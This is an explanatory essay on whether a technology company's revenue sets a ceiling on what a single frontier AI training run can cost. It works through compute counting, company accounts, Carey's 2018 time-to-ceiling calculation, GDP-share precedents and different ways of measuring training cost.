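# Company revenue as a ceiling on what one AI training run can cost

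## Training runs, company accounts and spending forecasts

A training run is one continuous computation that produces or substantially improves an AI model. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, pay for the largest runs. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimate that the cost of training a leading model has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Costs can't keep growing at that rate forever, so people who forecast AI progress often assume a spending ceiling, an amount that the cost of a single run will not exceed. One candidate is the revenue of the largest technology companies.

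### Counting the computation

An AI model of the current kind is a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer passes examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. All of this is arithmetic. The unit for counting it is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, which is a speed.)

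In 2018 OpenAI published a calculation of the compute used to train ResNet, an image-recognition network. Processing one picture took 11.4 billion multiplications, each paired with an addition, for a total of 22.8 billion operations. Learning from a picture takes about three times as many operations as processing it, and training made 128 passes through 1.2 million pictures. The total is about 10¹⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that training took 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 5×10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). It puts the growth of training compute since 2010 at 4.4 times a year and attributes most of that to higher spending.

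Researchers have found that a model's performance improves as it gets more adjustable numbers and more training data, a pattern described by scaling laws. Both require more computation, which gives companies a reason to pay for larger training runs. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-1 took about 2×10¹⁹ FLOP, GPT-2 about 2×10²¹, GPT-3 about 3×10²³ and GPT-4 about 2×10²⁵, so each generation used roughly a hundred times the compute of its predecessor.

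OpenAI named better algorithms and better data, alongside compute, as the drivers of progress. It pointed out that the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, used less than 10¹⁹ FLOP. But compute is much easier to measure than advances in algorithms or data. OpenAI also argued for counting the compute that goes into a single model, because that number is most likely to track how capable the best models are. This is why the ceiling applies to one run and not to everything a company spends on computing.

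### From dollars to compute

The link between money and compute is one multiplication:

compute (in FLOP) = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

If a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, a $100 million training run gets 10²⁶ FLOP. If the developer spends ten times as much on the next run, and better chips meanwhile double what a dollar buys, that run gets 2×10²⁷ FLOP, twenty times as much. A ceiling on spending therefore also limits compute, but the compute limit rises as hardware improves.

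The round price in the example is close to a real one. Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4's cost at $40 million. Dividing Epoch AI's compute figure for the model by that cost gives about 5×10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. The $40 million is an amortised cost, which charges the run only for the share of the hardware's useful life that it used. Acquiring the hardware cost about $800 million upfront.

Cottier and colleagues use a hardware improvement rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, or about 1.4 times. Multiplying this by spending growth of 2.4 times a year gives about 3.3 times a year, less than the 4.4 times in Epoch AI's data. But the two estimates cover different models and years, and the hardware rate leaves out one-off gains from calculating with less precise numbers.

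### A simplified set of company accounts

Revenue is the money a company takes in from sales during a period, before subtracting any costs. The amount the company is free to spend is much less. The table shows where $100 billion of revenue goes in an imaginary technology company, ignoring tax and interest.

| Line in the accounts | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 |
| Cost of serving customers | −40 |
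| Research and development | −20 |
| Sales, marketing and administration | −15 |
| Operating profit | 25 |
| Depreciation, added back | +15 |
| Operating cash flow | 40 |
| Capital expenditure | −30 |
| Free cash flow | 10 |

When a company buys a $5 billion cluster of chips, it pays the cash at once, but its accountants spread the cost over the years in which the chips are useful. Each year's share of the cost, called depreciation, lowers that year's profit but uses no cash. Adding depreciation back to profit gives operating cash flow, the cash the business has available for investment after its running costs. Subtracting capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, gives free cash flow.

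A training run can appear in two places in these accounts. If the company rents the computers, the rent is part of research and development and has already been subtracted from operating cash flow. If the company buys them, the purchase is capital expenditure, further down the table, and the run's share is charged to research and development later, as depreciation. By cancelling other research, the imaginary company could therefore put as much as $60 billion from a year's business into a run, more than its $40 billion of operating cash flow. Without outside money, it could not get near $100 billion unless it stopped serving its customers.

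Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and relies heavily on rented capacity, had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing. Serving customers cost $2.38 billion. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) estimates that training, research and internal use of the models cost at least $5.93 billion, or over a third of revenue. Any single training run cost less, because that figure covers every run and experiment in those six months as well as staff use of Claude. Amazon, by contrast, builds its own data centres. Its operating cash flow was $148.5 billion over the twelve months to the first quarter of 2026, but The Next Web (2026) reports that its free cash flow was only $1.2 billion. Capital expenditure accounted for nearly all of the difference.

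### Run rate and annual revenue

Fast-growing AI companies tend to publicise a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year, such as one month's revenue times twelve. Anthropic takes the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage, multiplies by 13, and adds twelve times its monthly subscription income, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column that relied on an unnamed source and is quoted in Willison (2026).

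A company's run rate equals its annual revenue when sales are flat, but the two differ when sales are growing. If monthly sales rise in even steps from $1 billion in January to $2 billion in December, revenue for the year is $18 billion, while the December run rate is $24 billion.

The gap between run rate and booked revenue has been much wider at Anthropic. Its run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025 (Patience, 2026, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*), but its accounts show revenue of $4.59 billion for the year (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic's IPO*). A forecaster who capped a run at one year's revenue would have got a ceiling about twice as high using the run rate as using booked revenue. The gap was larger still in 2026, when the run rate reached $81 billion (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*) but revenue for the first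 nine months was $33 billion (Mint, *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*).

A run rate equals the next twelve months' revenue only if sales hold steady. It is too low if sales keep growing, and it can be too high if customers cut their spending. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) point out in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could do so at any time. Analysts scale up costs in the same way. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* converts Anthropic's computing bill of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 into close to $40 billion a year.

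### Bounds, forecasts and anchors

A forecaster who writes "$100 billion" beside "largest training run" might mean that spending will not exceed $100 billion (an upper bound), that it will be about $100 billion by some date (a forecast), or that $100 billion is a known number to start from and then adjust (an anchor).

Different evidence counts against a bound, a forecast and an anchor. A single run above $100 billion would refute the bound. Runs at $1 billion would not, however many there were, though they would make it look rather useless. A forecast can be too high or too low, so it should come with a range. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* forecasts that the most expensive run will pass $233 billion in 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062. An anchor is a starting point for an estimate, so it is neither true nor false. A forecaster might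 start from a company's $100 billion of revenue, adjust down because most of it pays for other things, and adjust up because the company can borrow. The anchor can be judged by whether the starting number was informative and whether there were reasons for the adjustments.

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) assumed that a private company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment and the US government at most $200 billion, or 1% of the country's economic output. He based the company limit on research budgets, which are much smaller than revenue. Amazon and Google each had a yearly research budget of roughly $20 billion at the time. He called the resulting figures upper bounds and added that the growth of compute might stop sooner, for example if AI research proved less economically useful than people expected.

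A company's revenue can exceed its own best-case forecast, so the forecast is not a reliable upper bound. In October 2025, Anthropic's internal targets for its 2026 revenue run rate were $20 billion in the base case and up to $26 billion in the best case, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax (*Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026*, 2025). By May 2026, the run rate was $47 billion, Fortune (2026) reported.

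### Ability and willingness to pay

The limit on what a company will spend on a project is the smaller of its ability to pay and its willingness to pay. Ability to pay is the most it could raise from its own funds and from outside. Willingness to pay is the most it would choose to spend, given the return it expects. If a company could raise $50 billion for a training run but expects the model to bring in $10 billion over its life, it has no commercial reason to spend more than $10 billion.

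In 2018, companies' willingness to spend limited training runs more than their ability to pay did. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that was then the largest known experiment, cost about $10 million. Google's research budget for the previous year was $16.6 billion, enough to pay for an experiment a thousand times larger. This fits OpenAI's explanation that training runs had grown because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

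Revenue doesn't directly measure how much a company can spend. Muppidi and Hirsch report that Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion for the preceding six months. Investors had supplied much of the money it held. Even the richest companies now use outside financing. FactSet (2026) describes Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle turning to debt, new shares and large leases as their capital expenditure outgrows their cash flow.

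A company's ability to pay for a training run depends partly on investors' willingness to fund it. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) observe in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* that developers will struggle to raise enough capital unless investors believe that the returns justify the cost.

### Why forecasters want a ceiling

OpenAI's 2018 analysis found that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about tenfold a year. Carey calculated that at this pace, allowing for falling hardware prices, the cost of a run would reach his $20 billion private limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government limit in five or six. A breakthrough in specialised chips might let the trend continue for a decade.

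At the time, spending on training runs seemed to have plenty of room to grow. OpenAI said the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware of all kinds, while the hardware for the largest runs had cost less than $10 million. By 2026, capital expenditure on AI alone was approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

Forecasts of capability depend heavily on the year in which spending stops growing. At the growth rates given earlier, compute rises tenfold in about two years while spending grows 2.4 times a year. Once spending is flat, only better hardware adds compute, and a tenfold rise takes about seven years. A capability that needs a hundred times today's compute would arrive in just under four years if spending kept growing at that rate, in about six if spending flattened after three years, and in nearly nine if it flattened after two. In this example, a one-year error in the date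 when spending flattens shifts the capability forecast by almost three years.

This calculation is deliberately simple. It keeps the ceiling fixed, although revenue can grow, and ignores better algorithms, which get more from the same compute. Electricity or time may also limit training runs before money does. Epoch AI estimates that a network of US data centres could get enough electricity for runs of 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ FLOP. At 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, a run at the low end of that range would cost $20 billion on an amortised basis, well within Amazon's yearly operating cash flow. Runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year and could last a full year by around 2029, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Developers would then need more hardware to keep compute growing at the same rate.

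Some forecasts already depend on when funding will run out. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding cannot sustain the present pace of growth in training compute beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, the paper estimates, it would take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth.

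## The argument for a spending ceiling and how it is calculated

The argument that revenue limits the cost of a training run has four premises:

1. Someone has to pay for every training run.
2. Among private payers, technology companies have the most to spend.
3. A company cannot put more than one year's revenue into a single run.
4. The cost of the largest runs is growing faster than the revenue of the companies that pay for them.

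If all four hold, the growth in costs has to slow before a run costs as much as the yearly revenue of the company paying for it. The present cost, the revenue and the growth rates are enough to calculate the latest possible date for that slowdown.

Someone must pay for every training run, and there is good evidence that technology companies are currently the largest private payers. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put the capital expenditure of the five largest US technology firms at $380 billion in 2025, with roughly twice that amount forecast for 2026. A ceiling based on company revenue leaves out governments, which need a separate one.

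The limit of one year's revenue is a judgement, and the rest of the argument depends heavily on it. Running costs lower the true limit below revenue and outside money raises it, so accepting the premise means assuming that revenue is still a reasonable rough maximum.

The claim that costs outgrow revenue combines past growth rates, which can be measured, with the assumption that those rates will last until cost catches up with revenue. In 2018 the growth rates were so far apart that this assumption hardly seemed to matter. Alphabet (2018), Google's parent company, reported revenue growth of 23% for 2017, while by Carey's figures the cost of the largest experiments was rising five- to eightfold a year.

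The last step of the argument is arithmetic. If the cost of a training run keeps growing at a steady rate and company revenue grows at a slower one, the cost would eventually exceed revenue, however far below it starts. A year's revenue is only an upper bound, though, and a run may never cost close to that much.

### The time-to-ceiling formula

Let C be the cost of the largest run today, L the ceiling, and g the growth of cost in orders of magnitude a year. If growth continues unchanged, the cost after t years is C × 10^(g × t). Setting this equal to L and taking logarithms gives

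years to the ceiling = log₁₀(L / C) / g

The logarithm is the gap between today's cost and the ceiling in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and g is how many orders of magnitude costs grow each year. If a run costs $100 million today and the ceiling is $100 billion, the gap is three orders of magnitude. At 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, costs reach the ceiling in 7.5 years.

Forecasters seldom have g directly and usually calculate it from a doubling time for compute and a trend in hardware prices. A doubling time of d years equals growth of 0.301/d orders of magnitude a year. Because cost is compute divided by FLOP per dollar, g is the growth of compute minus the growth of FLOP per dollar, both in orders of magnitude a year.

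Multiplying the ceiling by a factor k adds log₁₀(k)/g years to the time needed to reach it, whatever the present cost. An error in the growth rate g scales the entire time, so halving g doubles it. The formula also assumes a fixed ceiling. If the ceiling rises at a steady rate, that rate must be subtracted from g.

### Carey's 2018 calculation

Carey needed a present cost, a growth rate and a ceiling. For the present cost he used AlphaGo Zero's, which he estimated in two ways. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had said that the hardware used to develop the program cost as much as $35 million. DeepMind also used that hardware for other projects, so Carey put AlphaGo Zero's share, with electricity and other costs, at $10 million to $30 million. His second estimate used the rates Google charged the public for its TPU chips. The final run would have cost $35 million at those rates, but he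 guessed that Google's own costs were about a tenth of that, which gave roughly $3 million for the final run and $3 million to $10 million for the whole experiment.

He settled on $10 million, which is probably too high for a single training run because it includes the cost of preliminary experiments. Starting from $3 million would make every date seven to nine months later.

Carey used OpenAI's finding that the compute in the largest experiments was doubling about every 3.5 months, or rising tenfold every 0.97 years. The long-run trend was for the price of computation to fall tenfold every four years, but in recent years a fall of that size had been taking closer to twelve. He combined these rates to estimate that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years (1.129 and 1.391 before rounding).

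His private ceiling of $20 billion was 2,000 times the cost at the time, or 3.30 factors of ten. Multiplying by the years per factor of ten gives 3.7 to 4.6 years. The government ceiling of $200 billion was 4.30 factors of ten above the same cost, which gives 4.9 to 6.0 years. He published in July 2018, so companies would have reached their limit between spring 2022 and early 2023, and the US government between spring 2023 and mid-2024.

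In a footnote, Carey treats 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases in compute per year and subtracts the price trend from it, but 0.97 is the number of years per tenfold increase. The correct growth rate for compute is 1/0.97, or 1.03 orders of magnitude a year. Subtracting 0.08 or 0.25 for falling hardware prices leaves 0.95 or 0.78, so costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years. The private range becomes 3.5 to 4.2 years and the government range 4.5 to 5.5, which is three to six months sooner.

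A few months can matter when the forecast compares compute at the ceiling with a threshold. One of Carey's thresholds was the compute needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years, which is 5.7×10²⁶ FLOP on the median estimate he used. In his shortest scenario for private companies, the largest experiment grows to 1.1×10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the requirement. With the corrected growth rate, it grows to only 6.3×10²⁶ FLOP, just above the requirement. I would not read much into either margin, because the brain estimates range over more than eleven orders of magnitude.

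The private sector can keep pace for longer only if computation gets cheaper or the ceiling rises. Carey calculated that new hardware a thousand times cheaper than under the existing price trend would add 3.4 to 4.2 years. For the trend in training computation to last much more than a decade, the economy itself would have to grow about tenfold a year.

### The same sum with revenue

Carey used a research budget as the private ceiling. Alphabet's 2017 revenue was $110.9 billion, nearly seven times its research budget. That is 4.04 orders of magnitude above $10 million, so at Carey's published growth rates, a run would cost as much as Alphabet's revenue after 4.6 to 5.6 years. Using revenue makes the ceiling five and a half times as high as Carey's but adds only ten to twelve months before a run would reach it.

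Using other figures from Alphabet's accounts in place of revenue gives similar results. Its operating cash flow of $37.1 billion puts the ceiling 4.0 to 5.0 years away. Its $101.9 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of 2017 gives almost the same result as revenue.

Even so, a year was enough to decide one dispute. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a House committee hearing that he expected the compute trend to continue for another five years on proven hardware. Carey called this bold, because his model predicted that private organisations would have dropped out by then. Five more years at Carey's growth rates would bring the cost of the largest experiment to somewhere between $39 billion and $268 billion. That whole range exceeds a $20 billion research budget, but Alphabet's revenue falls within it, so Brockman's prediction was at least affordable in principle if revenue was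 the ceiling.

The choice of ceiling made little difference in 2018 because costs were rising so fast. Cottier and colleagues later estimated a slower growth rate of 2.4 times a year, or 0.38 orders of magnitude. At that rate, moving from Carey's private ceiling to Alphabet's revenue adds almost two years before costs reach the ceiling. The table starts every calculation from $10 million and holds each ceiling fixed.

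| Ceiling | Amount | Years at Carey's published growth rates | Years at 2.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget of a large technology company | $20 billion | 3.7–4.6 | 8.7 |
| Alphabet's 2017 revenue | $111 billion | 4.6–5.6 | 10.6 |
| 1% of US GDP | $200 billion | 4.9–6.0 | 11.3 |
| World spending on computer hardware | $1 trillion | 5.6–7.0 | 13.2 |
| All of US GDP | $20 trillion | 7.1–8.8 | 16.6 |

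The highest ceiling is a thousand times the lowest. Training costs would reach the two ceilings about four years apart at Carey's rates, and about eight years apart at the slower rate.

### One per cent of national output

Carey's government ceiling was 1% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the same share in 2020. Her report, summarised in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, estimated when developers could obtain enough compute for transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Its main inputs included willingness to spend, hardware prices and the efficiency of algorithms.

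Cotra estimated how much companies would be willing to spend on a whole project, then what share of that would go to the final training run. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, she projected that the largest run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost would double every two years until 2040. Growth would then slow until spending reached 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, after which spending would grow with that economy at about 3% a year.

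A cost that doubles every two years grows by only 0.15 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, it takes nearly sixteen years to go from $1 billion to $233 billion, which was 1% of US GDP in 2021. Carey allowed at most six years to reach a similar sum, even though his runs initially cost a hundredth as much. Almost all of the disagreement comes from the growth rate.

The usual precedents for the 1% are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Carey put spending on the Manhattan Project at 1% of annual GDP and spending on NASA during Apollo at about 0.5%. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a report for the US Congress, gives 0.4% for each in its peak year.

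Much of the difference comes from which spending and which year's GDP each estimate uses. The source that Carey quotes for the Manhattan Project divides three years of spending, about $2 billion, by the GDP of 1945 alone. His figure for the moon landings includes all of NASA's 1966 budget of $4.5 billion, of which Apollo received $3.0 billion. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get*, agree with Stine on the Manhattan Project but put NASA's spending at Apollo's peak at 0.8% of GDP.

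If the payer has to find the money for a run within a year, the right precedent is a project's yearly spending as a share of GDP, and the evidence supports a ceiling nearer 0.4% than 1%. If the payer can spread the cost over several years, a project's total spending is the fairer comparison. By that measure, the Manhattan Project cost nearly 1% of one year's GDP, and Apollo's $19.4 billion over fourteen years was about 2.4% of GDP in 1966. Berg and Ho spread the cost. They suppose that the government invests $244 billion a year for three years and calculate that the resulting hardware could do a run of 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. That hardware costs far more than the annual sum, which looks like a cautious ceiling when taken alone.

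Replacing 1% with 0.4% brings the date forward by about half a year at Carey's growth rates, or by a little over a year if growth is 2.4 times a year.

It is less clear that an AI training run belongs with these projects. Both had a concrete goal and were driven by a foreign threat, and the government funded them fairly freely because it wanted the technology for its own use. Stine reports that the Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion against an original estimate of about $148 million, and that congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding.

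Stine's third case is federal research on energy technology after the oil shocks of the 1970s. The programme had several goals, some of them conflicting, and its success depended on whether the results could compete commercially. Its funding peaked at 0.1% of GDP, equivalent to about $20 billion in 2018, which happens to match Carey's private ceiling. The energy programme may be the closer precedent for a company that has to sell what its model can do.

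*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* also disagrees with Cotra's use of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program as anchors for 2100. The share of GDP that a government spent for a year or two in the last century is weak evidence about what companies will spend decades from now.

### All of GDP, and all the chips

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, extends OpenAI's compute trend until a single training run would cost more than the United States produces in a year.

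The calculation starts from the price of renting Google's TPU chips. It measures computation in petaFLOPS-days, each equal to 10¹⁵ operations a second for a full day, or 8.64×10¹⁹ FLOP. At the chip's advertised top speed, one petaFLOPS-day cost about $450. Training GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, or around $1.65 million at that price. The trendline, which doubled every 3.4 months, projected a model requiring just over a million petaFLOPS-days by the end of 2021, which would have cost over $450 million to train.

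From there they marked the dates at which the trendline would pass the cost of some famous projects:

| Benchmark | Cost | Date on the trendline |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, at today's scale | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | all of it | June 2026 |

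The time-to-ceiling formula gives the same dates. A doubling time of 3.4 months is equivalent to growth of 1.06 orders of magnitude a year. US GDP in 2021 was about $23.3 trillion, which is 4.7 orders of magnitude above $450 million. Starting from the end of 2021, growth at that rate would close the gap in 4.4 years, in June 2026.

Cheaper hardware would only slightly delay the point at which the trendline for training cost crosses GDP. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, the trendline would cross GDP in November 2026. If it doubled every two years, the crossing would come in May 2027. Even the faster improvement would subtract only 0.15 from a growth rate of 1.06 orders of magnitude per year.

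The Apollo benchmark is wrong. Lohn and Musser cited Stine's report for a yearly programme cost of 2.2% of GDP, but in that report 2.2% is Apollo's share of federal spending. Its share of GDP was 0.4%. Using that figure would make the benchmark about $80 billion and move its date to around February 2024.

A more general weakness is that the projection starts from the trendline rather than from a model that had been trained. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the trendline implied for its release date, and starting from GPT-3 instead would delay every projected date by eight or nine months. The cost estimates, however, are too low, because Lohn and Musser deliberately assumed that chips always run at top speed. They thought GPT-3 more likely cost $4.6 million, and using that figure would bring the dates forward by about five months. Neither correction makes much difference when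 the benchmark is as large as GDP.

Lohn and Musser used GDP only to show that the trend could not last, since nobody expected a country to spend its entire output on one model. They expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest, well before the cost of a model would reach GDP, because they thought even the cost of the search for the Higgs boson was an improbable sum to spend on one model in the near term. That forecast is a judgement about willingness to pay, and the GDP calculation does little to support it.

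They also ran the projection using chips instead of dollars. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year and that each lasted three years. If the trend continued, by December 2025 training a single model would require all of those chips running continuously for three years. If the true supply were ten times larger, the date would be only a year later. This ceiling applies whatever the buyer's budget, because it depends on how many chips exist.

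OpenAI used similar reasoning in 2018 when it compared the cost of the largest training runs with the world's hardware budget. The budget was more than 100,000 times larger, but with compute growing tenfold a year, that gap would close in six or seven years. The budget also combines spending by every buyer in the world, so it is of little use for estimating what one company could spend on one run.

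### Revenue beside the GDP share

None of these forecasts caps the cost of a run at a company's revenue, but the limit of 1% of US GDP is the closest in size. That limit was $233 billion. BroadcastPro ME's *YouTube ad revenue jumps to $8.6bn in Q4 2021* reports that Alphabet's revenue in 2021 was $257.6 billion. With costs growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, the cost of a run would rise from $233 billion to $257.6 billion in about six weeks.

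The match that year was a coincidence. In 2017 Alphabet's revenue was a little over half of Carey's 1% figure, and by 2021 revenue had more than doubled while the economy grew far more slowly. The two figures also have different justifications, since the GDP share comes from what a government once mobilised against a foreign rival, whereas revenue is money the paying company actually receives. Listed companies publish their revenue every quarter, but a ceiling based on it goes out of date much faster than one based on GDP.

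## What counts as the cost of one training run

The time-to-ceiling formula starts from the present cost of a run, which can be measured in several ways. GPT-4's final run cost $40 million on an amortised basis, but its hardware cost $800 million to buy. If the ceiling is fixed at $100 billion and the cost grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, it reaches the ceiling after 8.9 years starting from $40 million, or 5.5 years starting from $800 million.

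People who quote a training cost usually mean one of four things:

- the amortised cost of the final run, which is the share of the hardware's price that belongs to the weeks of training, usually with electricity added
- the cloud rental price, which is what the same chips would cost for the same hours from a company that rents out computers
- the programme cost, which is the final run plus the experiments, failed runs and staff that the developer needed to get there
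- the upfront cost, which is the full price of the computing cluster that must exist before the run can start

### AlphaGo Zero at $1.5 million and at $35 million

Published costs for AlphaGo Zero, the starting point of Carey's 2018 calculation, differ by a factor of more than twenty.

| Cost | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million | Final run, amortised | Epoch AI |
| $3 million | Final run at Google's presumed internal cost | Carey |
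| $3–10 million | Final run and experiments | Carey |
| $35 million | Final run at the public rental price | Carey |
| $35 million | Purchase of the hardware | Demis Hassabis, quoted by Carey |

The lowest figure comes from Ben Cottier's 2023 study for Epoch AI. He divided the program's training compute, about 3×10²³ FLOP, by what a dollar would buy on a typical graphics chip (GPU) of the time, about 2×10¹⁷ FLOP. He assumed the chips ran at 35% of their top speed and that their owner replaced them after two years. Cotra and Davidson used the same compute but only half as many FLOP per dollar, and got $2.8 million. Both estimates cover only the final run.

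The $35 million rental price comes from counting the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself in training. DeepMind (2017) listed the program as needing four of Google's TPU chips. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) points out that one four-chip machine, at 0.4 seconds a move, could make only 648,000 moves in three days. The program played 4.9 million games in that time. At 211 moves a game, it needed about 1,600 machines, or 6,400 TPUs. Google was renting out TPUs at $6.50 an hour each, which puts the three-day run at $3.0 million. DeepMind also trained a larger version for about forty days, which played 29 million games and probably took twice as long over each move, so the same method gives $35.4 million.

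"$3 million" can therefore mean the small run at public prices or, in Carey's notes, the large run at Google's internal cost. Carey guessed that Google paid a tenth of its public price, but later evidence suggests that this is too low. Cottier and colleagues find that costs calculated from cloud prices are, on average, only about twice those calculated by amortisation. In 2022 Google offered a 55% discount to customers who committed to three years. At half the public price, the large run would cost about $17 million.

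However, the price of the hardware supports Carey. A forty-day run takes up 5.5% of the hardware's life if that life is two years, and 5.5% of $35 million is $1.9 million. The public rental rate in 2018 seems to have been very high compared with the price of the chips. By the game-counting method, the long run needed about 5,700 TPUs. If the $35 million bought that many, each cost about $6,200, which is roughly what a customer would have paid to rent one for forty days at $6.50 an hour ($6,240). The chip count is an inference, but the price is plausible because Cottier and colleagues estimate that a TPU cost Google about $5,000, excluding the rest of the server.

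In 2023, Cottier thought that $1.5 million was too low and that the true cost was probably at least half of the $35 million, since DeepMind's other projects had probably used the hardware about as much as AlphaGo Zero had. That is hard to reconcile with amortisation, because it implies that forty days of training used up half of the hardware's useful life.

None of the five figures includes salaries. At Carey's growth rates, costs reach the ceiling 1.5 to 1.9 years later if they start from $1.5 million instead of $35 million. If costs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, the delay is 3.6 years.

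### Spreading the price of a cluster

The simplest amortisation formula is

amortised cost = (length of the run / useful life of the hardware) × number of chips × price per chip

Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 trained on roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *Slowdown After 2028*, which puts the cost of such a system at $4 billion to $5 billion with everything included. At $5 billion, the system costs $50,000 per chip, including the surrounding equipment. If the hardware lasts two years, a three-month run uses an eighth of its life and so costs $625 million. If it lasts five years, the same run costs $250 million.

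Cottier and colleagues avoid picking a replacement date. Their hardware loses value because better chips keep appearing, at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, and the run costs whatever value the hardware loses while it is going on. For runs much shorter than a year, this is close to

amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of ten. A three-month run on the $5 billion cluster costs about $400 million. A year-old cluster is worth 72% of its original value, so an identical run on it costs about $290 million.

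Renting the chips would cost a similar amount. Ninety days on 100,000 chips is 216 million chip-hours, which at $2 each is $432 million. So $500 million is a reasonable round figure for the three months, and is a tenth of the upfront cost. The ratio depends on the length of the run. GPT-4's hardware cost twenty times as much as its final run.

The other $4.5 billion pays for the rest of the cluster's life, when it can serve customers or run experiments. But somebody has to raise that money before the training run, because the cluster must be built before a developer can buy three months of its time.

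### The 2024 baseline

Cottier and colleagues made the most thorough historical estimate, covering 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. For each model, they looked up or estimated the chip's price and multiplied it by about 1.6 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network connecting the servers. They then amortised the result with the formula above and added the cost of electricity.

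The estimated growth rate of 2.4 times a year has a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Measuring cost by cloud rental prices or by the upfront cost of the hardware gives 2.5, so the choice of measure hardly affects growth, although it greatly changes the level of the cost. The choice of models affects growth more. Google doesn't sell its TPUs, so their cost is partly guesswork, and leaving out the models that depend on those guesses raises growth to about 3 times a year. At that rate, a cost three orders of magnitude below its ceiling would reach it in 6.4 years rather than 7.9.

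The AI chips account for 44% of the cost of the final run alone on average, the rest of the server for 29%, the network for 17% and energy for 9%. The shares change when the whole development programme is included, which the study did for four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3.

| Part of the programme cost | Share |
|---|---|
| Computing hardware, amortised | 47–64% |
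| Research and development staff, including shares in the company | 29–49% |
| Energy | 2–6% |

The staff share is the least certain of these. The study used each model's list of contributors and assumed that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of their time on the model, except for Gemini Ultra, where the assumption varied by role. Gemini Ultra listed 941 people and has the highest staff share.

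Individual cost estimates are much less reliable than the growth rate. For models trained on GPUs, the study estimates that its amortised costs are accurate to within a factor of three or four, and its upfront costs to within a factor of two. There are few reported costs to check them against. Meta's training log for OPT-175B implies a cost of $1.98 million, whereas the study's methods give $1.5 million at cloud prices and only $0.7 million amortised. All the figures exclude data centre buildings, bought training data and interest on loans, so the upfront costs in particular are too low for anyone who must also build the data centre.

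### GPT-4.5 and the one-gigawatt data centre

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s over 90 to 165 days. The cluster size is based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. OpenAI rented its computers, so the estimate uses a rental price, $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of the three ranges gives about $400 million. The three low ends together would give $130 million and the three high ends $1.2 billion, though the inputs are unlikely to all be off in the same direction.

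Much of the apparent tenfold rise from GPT-4's $40 million to GPT-4.5's cost two years later comes from switching from amortised cost to cloud prices. Growth of 2.4 times a year would take GPT-4's amortised cost to $230 million in two years, and doubling that to convert it to cloud prices gives $460 million. GPT-4.5's cost was therefore about on trend.

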